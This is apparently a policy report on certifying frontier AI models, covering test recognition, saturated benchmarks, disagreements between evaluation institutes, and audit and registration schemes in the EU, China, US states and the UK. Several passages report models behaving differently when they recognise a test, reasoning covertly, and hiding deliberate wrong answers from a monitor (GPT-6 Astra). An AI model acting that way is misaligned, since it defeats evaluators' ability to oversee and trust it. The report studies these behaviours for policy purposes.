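A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) instead examined the internal activity of six models and found that, in all six, it differed between test prompts and prompts from real use.

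The evidence that models behave differently when they recognise a test is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers strengthened or weakened a model's awareness of being tested. In some, this changed the model's behaviour on safety tests, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. Other work found that models that mention being tested often behave more safely. Yet Knecht and colleagues, whose study the paper also covers, found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models. Recognising a test therefore does not prove that a model is misleading its testers.

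A model that doesn't mention being tested may still have noticed. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the first guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, warns evaluators about this. It asks them to report any sign that a model recognized the test along with the results.

Test recognition would undermine the rule of three in particular. As Kaur points out, a model that recognises a test might follow one policy throughout it. Its 300,000 clean answers would then all reflect that policy, and another 300,000 would add almost no evidence.

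*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment, a judgement of whether a model tends to behave as its developer intends, because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That decision was sensible, but a certifier who followed the same policy would have to refuse to certify models that might be safe, and their developers could do little to prove their safety.

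The same paper describes a partial remedy. Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently in tests, then adjusted its internal activity to make it act in a test as it would with real users. Testers need access to the model's internals to do this, so for closed models they would need the developer's help.

### Tests that models outgrow

A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score near the top and the differences between their scores could be due to chance. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) compared the top five scores on each of 60 language benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were already saturated.

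Benchmarks with more questions took longer to saturate. Older ones were more often saturated, though that trend could be due to chance. Keeping the questions secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret questions, which is too few to tell whether secrecy has an effect.

Saturation isn't necessarily a problem for a certifier. A driving test doesn't have to rank the best drivers, and if nearly everyone passes, that may simply mean that people have learned to drive. Saturation is more of a problem in tests for dangerous knowledge. Once every new model answers nearly all the questions in a virology quiz, the quiz can't show that any of them is harmless. The high scores don't show that the models are dangerous either, because helping somebody in a laboratory takes more than answering questions.

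Testers then have to build a harder test, as UK AISI did with its Zero Energy network, and somebody has to set a new pass mark. If this happened every year or two, certificates from different years would be based on different tests and pass marks. A buyer who saw that both Osprey and its successor had passed could not conclude that they were equally safe.

### When institutes disagree

Two competent laboratories should get roughly the same result from the same product. In autumn 2024 the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) tried this with AI for the first time. The American, British and Singaporean institutes each tested Meta's open-weight model Llama-3.1 405B on the same public benchmarks. Their scores, in per cent, were:

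| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K), before correction | 89.9 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K), after correction | 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (SQuAD2.0) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The institutes compared their code and traced the gap in mathematics to how their software extracted answers and limited answer length. The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different instructions. The American institute had spent more time improving its instructions, which asked the model to reason step by step.

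The British and American institutes each reported a margin of error of less than half a point for the model's reading score, yet their scores were more than nine points apart. A margin of error usually covers only chance variation within one set-up, not differences between teams' set-ups. With a pass mark of 80, the model would have passed when tested by the American institute and failed when tested by the British and Singaporean ones. These were also simple written tests, which are much easier to repeat than an attack on a simulated network.

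The network's second exercise, reported in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), tested chatbots' safeguards in languages from Cantonese to Telugu. The third examined AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. According to the AI Security Institute, the best safety pass rates in any language were about 57% for one agent and 35% for the other, compared with about 99% in the earlier conversational exercise. The models and tasks had changed, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that a chatbot's good result shouldn't be used to certify an agent.

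For the hacking part of the third exercise, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia ran two models on two benchmarks and varied the settings one at a time. Seah and colleagues report that the choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Rewording the instructions or removing a tool had no significant effect, which is more encouraging than the 2024 results. Results also depended heavily on chance. On one benchmark of 79 tasks, each model had mixed results on about half the tasks, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. A certifier would have to decide in advance how many attempts to allow and whether one success is enough to fail the model.

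*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each of the network's ten members did in the three published exercises. It found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, while others contributed translations, tasks or analysis. Kenya's researchers, for example, wrote new fraud tasks for the third exercise, but the records don't show them running a model. The United States did not take part in that exercise. Fewer governments have therefore independently repeated one another's work than the long lists of participants suggest.

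In June 2026 Singapore and South Korea published a closer comparison, *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Baek, Noh and colleagues, 2026). The two countries' institutes agreed on 12 everyday office tasks, and then each built its own software to test how agents handle private data. None of the three agents tested completed every task both correctly and safely. The researchers also counted how often an agent failed before it reached the risky step. An agent that never manages to send an email can't leak anything in it, so it may look safe only because it is incompetent. A certifier who missed this could approve such a model, and a more capable version with the same habits could then leak data.

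The network has since agreed on basic guidance for evaluators, who should refine their prompts on one set of questions and report results from another, record all settings, and check that they haven't received a degraded copy of the model. Records of these settings would have helped explain the 2024 discrepancies sooner. But the guidance doesn't cover tests of agents, attacks on safeguards or the interpretation of results, all of which a certificate for Osprey would need.

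Disclosure is another obstacle. In the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agree that other teams should in principle be able to repeat an evaluation, but leave open how much to share when the details could help someone reproduce a dangerous ability.

### How much certainty a certificate needs

Supporters of certification can reply that regulators in other fields don't wait for certainty. International guidelines for medicines suggest testing a new drug for long-term use on about 1,500 people. By the rule of three, a side effect that affects one patient in 500 could go unnoticed in that group. Regulators still approve the drug if its benefits are large enough, then collect reports from doctors and restrict or withdraw it if necessary.

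Mechanical and electrical engineers certify products that pass a set number of tests without a failure, a practice that *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) describes as well established. They choose a level of reliability and a level of confidence, then calculate how many tests they need. The certificate covers only the chosen level of reliability.

Aviation authorities expect catastrophic failures of an aircraft's systems to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Certifiers establish this through tests of components, analysis of the design and backup systems, rather than by flying prototypes for enough hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that showing a failure rate of one in a billion by sampling alone would take about three billion runs of a computer program without a failure. Mathematical proofs that cover most of a program's possible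 inputs can similarly reduce that number greatly, because testers then need to sample only the rest. Nobody can yet provide comparable proofs of how a large language model will respond to any request, so AI testers have to rely much more on sampling.

AI models also face deliberate attackers. A rare side effect occurs roughly at random among patients, but an attacker can search for the one request in 100,000 that works and then share it. After that, the failure rate measured in testing no longer describes how often the model will fail in use. This is the weakest point in the comparison with medicines, at least for misuse, though it matters less for accidental faults.

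How certain an official must be before approving a model depends on how much worse it would be to release a dangerous model than to delay a safe one. Kaur adapts a standard rule from decision theory. If releasing a dangerous model would be 100 times as bad, the official should approve a model only when the chance that it is dangerous is below about 1%. Osprey's 3.4% would be too high, and the test would have to catch about 91.5% of dangerous models to lower it enough. If releasing a dangerous model would be only 10 times as bad, the limit would be about 9%, well above Osprey's figure. Choosing the ratio, like setting a pass mark, is partly a political decision.

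Refusing to certify a model protects nobody if its developer may release it anyway, as developers can in most countries. If a government instead blocked every model that failed the test in the first example, it would stop 70 of the 100 dangerous models and delay 45 harmless ones. That might well be worthwhile, even though passing the test would not show that a model was safe.

### A certificate for one hazard, one version and one year

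A certificate could also be much more limited. One for Osprey might read: "In March, two independent teams each spent 200 hours trying to get usable chemical weapons instructions from Osprey 1.2 with its safeguards on. Neither succeeded. This certificate expires after one year, or earlier if the company changes the model or its safeguards."

This wording avoids several of the problems. It makes no claim about biology, hacking or a later version. The expiry date limits the harm from outgrown tests, and using two teams makes the result less likely to depend on one laboratory's software. The wording also follows Kaur's main recommendation, to claim only as much as the evidence supports. For failures as common as one in 100, a few hundred varied prompts can support a useful claim.

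The certificate would still be weak evidence about very rare failures or about attackers who had more than 200 hours. If Osprey recognised both teams' work as a test, the second team's results would add less evidence than they seemed to. A year may also be too long for the certificate to last, because attackers would keep developing new methods against the same model, and somebody might publish a successful one in April. The certifier would need a way of hearing about new attacks and the power to withdraw the certificate at once. The certificate's wording would be nearly useless for an open-weight model, because anyone can remove such a model's safeguards.

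Certifiers could be more confident about a model with a wide margin of safety. Suppose testers removed Osprey's safeguards, trained it further on chemistry and gave it a very large budget, and it still failed at the early steps of making a weapon. An attacker would then have to do much better than the testers to get real help from it, so small errors in the test would matter less.

The most capable models have the narrowest safety margins. OpenAI put its own model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in its highest risk category for hacking, so a certifier could not truthfully say that the model lacks the ability to hack. The certifier could say only that the model's safeguards hold, and a single new jailbreak could make that untrue.

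## Certification, permits and audits in operation

Some governments have introduced certificates, registration or compulsory audits for AI without waiting for better tests. Most of these schemes check things that are easier to assess than whether a frontier model is dangerous, such as a company's paperwork or a chatbot's answers to a list of questions.

| Scheme | Who checks | Against what | If the check goes badly | Position in December 2026 |
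|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Usually the maker, sometimes an approved outside body | The AI Act and technical standards | No lawful sale; fines up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| China, public generative AI services | The company, then officials | Content and training data rules with numerical pass marks | No public launch | Hundreds of services registered |
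| California, SB 53 | No routine outside check | The developer's own published framework | Fine of up to $1 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | No routine outside check | The developer's own published framework | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | An auditor the developer hires | The Act and the developer's own framework | Fine of up to $1 million, then $3 million | Audits start in January 2028 |
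| White House accord | An auditor the developer hires | The developer's own controls | Nothing specified | Developers to hire auditors by 31 December |
| UK assurance roadmap | Nobody yet | Professional standards still to come | Nothing specified | Voluntary |

### Europe's certificates for products

The EU's AI Act calls a system high-risk because of its use, however capable the model inside it may be. The listed uses include sorting job applications, marking exams and deciding who gets credit. AI that serves as a safety component in a lift or a medical device can also count. Osprey alone would not be a high-risk system, but a recruitment tool built on it would be. (The AI Office supervises Osprey itself under separate rules, which don't require a certificate.)

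Before selling the recruitment tool, its maker has to manage the risks, check the data for bias, keep logs and make sure a person can overrule the software. The maker records all this in a technical file, signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. For most of the listed uses, no outside organisation checks the maker's assessment before the product is sold. Some biometric systems need a certificate from a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved, and products such as medical devices go through their existing certification procedures.

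European law addresses the objection that AI changes too fast to certify. A notified body's certificate lasts at most four or five years, and a substantial change to the system requires a new assessment. Makers can describe planned changes in advance and have the first assessment cover them.

The late technical standards caused more trouble. The Act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, for example, without giving a figure. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies, but without such a standard, it has to guess what an inspector will accept. In May 2023 the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write the standards by April 2025. They missed the deadline, and the first draft went out for public comment only in October 2025.

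In November 2025 the European Commission proposed an amendment to delay the duties. It took effect in July 2026, days before the duties for the listed uses were due to start. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, 16 months later than planned, and the duties for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than planned.

The delay supports the argument that standards are slow, but it has little to do with the difficulty of measuring dangerous abilities. Checking an exam-marking program for bias is much easier than showing that a model can't help someone make a nerve agent. The committees mainly had to get companies, governments and campaigners from many countries to agree. The Act also allowed the Commission to write its own common specifications if the standards were late. The Commission instead asked for more time, as part of a package meant to reduce the burden of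 regulation on business, so the delay was at least partly a political choice.

Because of the postponement, there is no evidence yet on whether the assessments make high-risk systems safer.

### China's register

China has come closest to licensing chatbots. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. In practice this covers most general chatbots. The company tests its own model and sends the results to the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials put their own questions to the model and may ask for changes. The procedure is formally a filing, but companies wait for acceptance before they launch.

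A government technical committee published detailed requirements in February 2024, only six months after the rules took effect. They list 31 risks, from content that threatens state power to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets, and they include numerical pass marks:

- The company keeps a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and samples at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must be acceptable.
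- The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions that it ought to refuse.
- It must refuse no more than 5% of a set that it ought to answer, including questions about Chinese politics and history.

The last requirement stops a company from passing with a model that refuses everything. A national standard with the same approach replaced these requirements in November 2025.

A government that wants a pass mark can therefore set one quickly, but this one is generous by the standards of the previous section. A model could give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass, whereas just showing a failure rate below about 0.3% would take 1,000 acceptable answers out of 1,000. This pass mark may be tolerable for embarrassing political remarks, which an official can recognise on reading and which do limited harm individually, but it would be far too lax for weapons instructions.

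The regulator counted 302 registered services by the end of 2024 and 611 by the start of November 2025. Several hundred apps built on registered models had gone through a lighter procedure. These totals show that the system can process many models, but the regulator publishes only the names of services it accepts, not the number it rejects, so readers cannot tell how selective it is.

Registration hasn't made Chinese models hard to misuse for hacking. Moonshot AI is subject to the registration rules, yet British and American testers found that the safeguards on its Kimi K3 did nothing to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. The rules cover services offered to the public in mainland China, so they do little about what foreigners do with downloaded model parameters.

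### Three American states without a laboratory

California, New York and Illinois enforce duties on frontier developers without running a state testing laboratory or requiring an official to approve models. Their laws apply most heavily to companies that have more than $500 million in annual revenue and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York.

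Illinois requires annual independent audits under a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the audits as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws, and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) confirms that neither law has an equivalent.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the developer set much of the standard. Suppose Osprey's maker has promised in its framework that two separate teams will attack the safeguards before every release, but in 2028 the auditor finds from the records that only one team did. The auditor reports a material deviation, along with the company's explanation and recommendations for improvement. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy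 of the report. Osprey stays on sale, though the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million for a first violation, which is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company covered by the audit rule.

If the company had promised only one team, it would have had no deviation to report. The Act limits this weakness by requiring the framework to cover ten subjects, including danger thresholds, the use of outside assessors and the risks of models used internally, but the company chooses the thresholds.

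The auditor must not have a financial stake in the developer, and the developer must not make payment depend on the findings. These rules are sensible, but the developer still chooses its auditor each year. There are few frontier developers, so an auditor that annoys one could lose a large share of its business.

Access is also limited. Auditors may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for their work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can require them to read the materials on its premises and forbid copying or taking notes. The Act doesn't expressly mention access to the model, so an auditor who wanted to test whether Osprey still helped a patient user might have to argue for it. State officials have a right only to the redacted report.

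From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This requirement resembles a permit, but the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not what its models can do. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 for a whole year.

### Who would supply the technical judgement

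Under the Act, reports go to the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, which has experience with disasters rather than language models. Developers must also send it summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The EU's powers largely don't cover internal use. The agency can charge developers for the cost of administering the law, so it could hire some specialists. But with a redacted report and a summary, a specialist can do little more than check whether the company's reasoning makes sense.

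The auditors would therefore have to supply most of the expertise. They must have experience of working with experts in frontier model safety and follow "generally accepted auditing standards". Accountants have such standards for financial statements, but frontier AI safety has none as settled. Bramwell (2026), in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, complains that the law requires an audit by a profession that does not exist. That is a little harsh, since firms such as Irregular already test frontier models. But breaking into simulated networks doesn't teach them how to audit a company's controls, and large accounting firms that know how to audit controls lack experience of testing models.

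Supporters of auditing hope that reputation will keep auditors honest. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, from the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, recalls that the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed after approving the accounts of Enron, the energy company brought down by fraud. The comparison is only partly encouraging, because Enron's bankruptcy exposed the bad audit, while an auditor who misses a rare fault in Osprey might keep a good reputation for years, until somebody finds and exploits it.

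The same article describes attempts to create the missing profession of AI auditor. Virginia's legislature has asked a commission to recommend how to license AI auditors, which could lead to a bill in early 2027. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a registry with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. The Transparency Coalition adds that unregistered people and companies may not audit AI. The second law, SB 813, was originally much more ambitious.

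### How California's certificates disappeared

Under an early draft of SB 813, the attorney general would have approved private organisations, for three years at a time, to certify AI models and applications (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The organisations would have withdrawn certificates from models and applications that no longer met their requirements. If a certified model injured somebody, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care, unless the victim could show otherwise. This presumption closely resembled the safe harbour in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

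Legislators removed both the certificates and the presumption. By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a state commission that would write two levels of standard, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for safety. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for a July hearing, lists AI safety groups among the supporters and technology trade associations among the opponents. The commission and its standards were then dropped from the bill too.

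The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations". The agency must consider their technical staff, methods and independence, and must have a procedure for suspending or removing them. This report calls such recognition accreditation. No developer has to hire one of these organisations, and the law says it doesn't amount to state endorsement of any model. In a lawsuit, an audit under the new criteria counts as relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case.

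*Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls this a "voluntary flexible framework". The evidence doesn't establish that industry got the certificates dropped. Consumer advocates also had reason to object to the early draft, because the presumption of reasonable care would have made it harder for injured people to win in court.

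What remains could still help Illinois by providing a list of competent auditors. But California's criteria are due on the day Illinois's audit rule takes effect, so developers may have to choose their first Illinois auditors before any state has decided who is qualified.

### The White House accord

The federal government has asked for audits without requiring them. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed an accord called the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) notes that companies seem free to choose their outside auditors and keep the findings private. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes the terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism, and self-policing.

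The accord had no deadlines at first, but the companies agreed on some with a White House task force in early December, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December, each company is to set up an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to convene an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

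The auditors will therefore arrive a month before the standards they are to check are due. This could help if a company lets its auditor criticise the drafts, but an auditor who has helped write a standard is less independent when judging it. Stan also notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could keep its promise by signing a contract on 31 December and never showing anyone the result.

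The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop shared standards and best practices, Mascellino reports. If they publish these, state legislators could adopt them. Illinois already requires frameworks to address industry best practice. A federal audit requirement would need a law such as the FRONTIER Act, but LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows no action on the bill since the day in July when it was introduced and referred to committees.

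### Britain's decision to start with the auditors

The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) gives the clearest official account of why a government might postpone certification. It put Britain's AI assurance industry, which checks and reports on whether AI systems can be trusted, at more than 524 companies and about £1 billion a year, and projected that it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035. The government also acknowledged that the quality of the industry's services was unclear. None of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from an organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation body.

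To improve quality, the government considered certifying or registering individual professionals, certifying the processes they use (such as a method for finding bias), or accrediting firms. It chose to begin with the professionals. A consortium would spend its first year on a voluntary code of ethics, a skills framework and a list of the information assessors need from their clients. A formal certification or registration scheme would come later.

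The roadmap postponed process certification partly because technical standards were new and few firms had adopted them, so a certificate might suggest agreement that didn't exist. Assurance firms also often combine methods to suit a client, which makes any one method hard to certify in isolation. Certification is also slow and expensive. The roadmap cites a 2021 survey on the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of computer products. The survey found that approval took six months to a year on average and that many firms stayed out because of the cost.

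The government had a similar objection to accrediting assurance firms. Their services vary so much that general requirements would be hard to write, and there were too few standards to judge them against. But the government saw a possible start in ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against the standard.

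Under that arrangement, UKAS would check the certifying body. The certifying body would check how Osprey's maker assigns responsibility, keeps records and handles risks, but neither body would necessarily test Osprey itself.

Certifying AI products was "beyond the scope" of the roadmap. The government therefore explained why it was postponing two other options but did not assess product certification, which would apply most directly to a frontier model.

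Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in a personal capacity, proposed in November 2026 that the government revive accreditation of firms. The AI Security Institute would help set requirements for firms that check AI in critical infrastructure, and UKAS would certify ("accredit", in this report's terms) the firms that met them. Government buyers would have a list of vetted suppliers, and the firms could use the recognition to win private customers.

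Starting with infrastructure would avoid some of the difficulty of writing one set of requirements for a whole industry. The institute's staff would also bring experience that UKAS lacks, because they have spent three years learning how tests of frontier models go wrong. The two writers acknowledge that ministers would have to widen the institute's role and that the extra work might distract its staff from testing. The proposal would still leave the models uncertified.

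### Measurement or political will

The institutes' defenders say that governments don't certify frontier models because nobody can measure the models' safety well enough. Politicians who want regulation more often blame a lack of will. Pritzker said that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass a law like his (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*). He and McNerney are Democrats criticising a Republican administration, so their complaint is unsurprising.

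The defenders are right about certificates of general safety. China has the political will and a mandatory approval process for companies, but its detailed pass marks apply to a chatbot's answers and training data, which officials can inspect directly. No scheme in the table certifies that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability.

But many of the other gaps have nothing to do with measurement. Illinois could have let its own officials read the unredacted audit report. The White House could have asked companies to publish their auditors' findings, or at least to set a date for them. Either government could have asked developers to finish an audit before releasing a new model. None of these steps requires a better test for chemical weapons knowledge, so immature science is a poor explanation for leaving them out. Security, commercial secrecy and fear of delay are more plausible reasons.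 These are political judgements, though some may be good ones.

Europe had the political will to pass a demanding law, but the standards for meeting it still came late. Most makers of high-risk AI there assess themselves, so they need detailed standards to know what will satisfy an inspector later. American medicines law in 1938 avoided this problem by giving the decision to officials, who could judge each company's evidence as it arrived. An AI certifier with expert staff could also start with less detailed standards. Britain and the US federal government have such staff in their testing institutes but have given them no power over releases. Illinois has created legal duties but has no testers.

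Anthropic, a leading developer, has changed its mind about how long to wait. In 2024 it said it was "not obvious" which standards would be appropriate and that the way to find out was to try a prototype, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. By June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted mandatory outside testing for hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and the automation of AI research, with power to block or reverse a release. He compared this to aircraft regulation. Anthropic can afford the tests more easily than a small rival, so it has an interest in requiring them, but it would also be giving a regulator power over its own launches.

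Amodei's proposal would use the strongest evidence testers can now produce, because a failure is much easier to confirm than a pass. Governments mainly lack the political will to create a power to stop models that fail. Certifying that a model is safe would still require better measurement, which legislatures cannot produce by passing a law.

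## The record so far: do state evaluators keep pace with new models?

A power to block dangerous models would be useful only if a government could test each important model in time. So far the record is mixed. UK AISI gets access to many of the strongest models before launch, but sometimes only for days, and its hardest tests can become too easy for new models within months. The US center has carried out dozens of evaluations on about an eighth of UK AISI's budget, and it has no permanent director.

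Outsiders can at least partly measure five aspects of how well state evaluators keep pace: the share of major models they see before launch, how long they get with each, how soon they publish, whether their tests stay hard enough, and how much staff, money and computing power they have.

### Which models testers saw before launch

When developers release a major model, they usually publish a system card, a document that describes the model's abilities, risks and test results. The table draws on these cards, the institutes' pages and press reports. It covers major releases since late November 2025, though not all of them.

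| Model | Released | Government test before launch |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | Unclear; UK tested it that spring |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | Unclear; UK tested it that spring |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Unclear; UK and US tested the published model |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Unclear; US tested Fable 5's safeguards |
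| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Unclear; UK tested the published model |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 30 June 2026 | Unclear |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | Unclear |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | UK and US, after the online launch but before the download |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | UK |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | About 1 September 2026 | Anthropic refused the UK access to Mythos 5.1; US unclear |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | UK |
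| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | 22 September 2026 | Unclear |
| Gemini 4 (four models) | Autumn 2026 | Unclear |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Unclear; UK published a test in December |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 November 2026 | UK |

"Unclear" means only that a test before launch is unconfirmed. Some of these models may well have had one.

Four of the 12 rows for American models show a confirmed government test before launch, all by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The institute had an early copy of Opus 4.5, for example, and Anthropic included the institute's cyber range results in its system card for Opus 5. Four is a minimum, since the institute published its results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at around the time those models came out and so probably had early access to both.

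In the only confirmed refusal, Anthropic declined to let the institute test Mythos 5.1, a very capable model, before release, which caused concern in the British government, according to a Financial Times report summarised in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026). Anthropic describes Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards. British testers could therefore still examine the public version after launch, but its stricter safeguards would make it harder to tell what the model can do.

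The table probably undercounts American tests, because the US center has agreements with five large developers but published little about their models and has now stopped publishing. The best available figure comes from NIST, which said on 5 May 2026 that the center had done more than 40 evaluations but didn't give a starting date. That averages at least 1.3 a month if the count starts at the center's founding in November 2023, or about two a month if it starts with the first testing agreements in August 2024. We can't calculate what share of new models the center tested, because the count may include models that were already on sale and several evaluations could concern the same model.

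British totals are just as vague. In December 2025 the AI Security Institute said it had tested more than 30 models in its first two years, or a little over one a month. The science department that ran the institute repeated "more than 30" in its annual report the following July (DSIT, 2026). The number had presumably risen by then, but these figures don't show whether the institute sped up in 2026, as developers did.

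### Days to test and weeks to publish

Executive Order 14409 allows a government review of up to 30 days. Testers have had much less time for some of the most important models. AISI's hacking test of GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, took four days. That was enough for 12 attempts because the model worked quickly and staff could run several at once. At the median time per attempt, running all 12 one after another would have taken nearly eight days.

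AISI ran out of time while testing GPT-6 Astra in September. Its staff wanted to know whether a person or a program could catch the model misbehaving by reading its written reasoning. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the results of four short tests. In one, the model solved mathematics problems without writing down any reasoning. AISI measured the difficulty it could manage this way at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warned that the model might have seen some of the problems in training. In another test, staff told the model to follow a rule about how it worded its reasoning, and it complied in 93% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

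A model that can think without writing, and can control what it writes, may be able to hide its intentions. The obvious next step was to give GPT-6 Astra long tasks and see whether it got past a monitor. AISI was unable to complete those tests and cautioned that limited time had restricted the depth of its analysis. OpenAI ran its own monitoring tests but launched the model without the outside check that would have followed up AISI's warning.

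AISI usually publishes within a month of a launch:

| Model | Launch | British findings published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 22 October 2024 | 19 November 2024 | 28 days |
| o1 | 5 December 2024 | 18 December 2024 | 13 days |
| Kimi K3 | 16 July 2026 | 23 July 2026 | 7 days |
| GPT-6 Astra (unauthorised attacks) | 3 September 2026 | 28 September 2026 | 25 days |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (hacking) | 17 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 14 days |

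In these few examples, publication is no slower than in 2024, although the tests have become far more elaborate. But new models now replace old ones sooner. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra, and AISI published its findings on the older model's unauthorised attacks a third of the way through that period. GPT-6 Astra's results on the Zero Energy network took 89 days to appear, two weeks after its successor's release.

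Developers and British officials get the findings earlier, so the delay mainly affects customers, foreign governments and people who defend private networks. AISI can act faster when it needs to, and it disclosed a serious incident in its own testing about a week after finding it (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*).

### Whether the tests stay hard enough

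Models now pass some of the institutes' tests much more often than before. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* shows that success rates on tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself without permission rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, which leaves limited room for further increases.

Developers also struggle to keep their tests hard enough for new models. When it tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI found that two of its four tests of practical laboratory knowledge might have become too easy. It is retiring two of its three tests of advanced biological design, and it has dropped two tests of resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages and files. Even new tests can be too easy. The model's system card introduced SRE-Bench, a set of 262 problems in working out how compiled software functions, and GPT-6 Astra solved 99.2% of them within four attempts each.

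AISI's best tests also take a long time to build. Staff spent five months on the Zero Energy network, and they estimate that the length of hacking task models can complete more than doubles in that time. They therefore have to design tests for models that don't exist yet. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to beat Zero Energy, but the two Astra models now differ on it only in speed and cost. So far, neither Kimi K3.1 Pro nor Claude Mythos 5 has beaten the hardest of the institute's newer networks.

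Stronger safeguards also make testing slower. AISI compared two models released six months apart and found that, for certain kinds of malicious request, experts needed 40 times as much effort to get past the newer model's safeguards. At that rate, a team that spent an hour on the older model would need a working week for the newer one. By May 2026, the testers had still found major safety gaps in every leading model they had examined, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

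A harder test doesn't help if the model underperforms on purpose. OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to answer some questions about dangerous subjects wrongly and to avoid detection. A monitor that read the model's reasoning detected fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did this covertly. Because the model was following instructions, the experiment is evidence that it can hide deliberate mistakes, but not that it tends to do so unprompted. The result still weakens any argument that a low score proves a model harmless, and state testers also depend on such scores.

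### Staff, money and computing power

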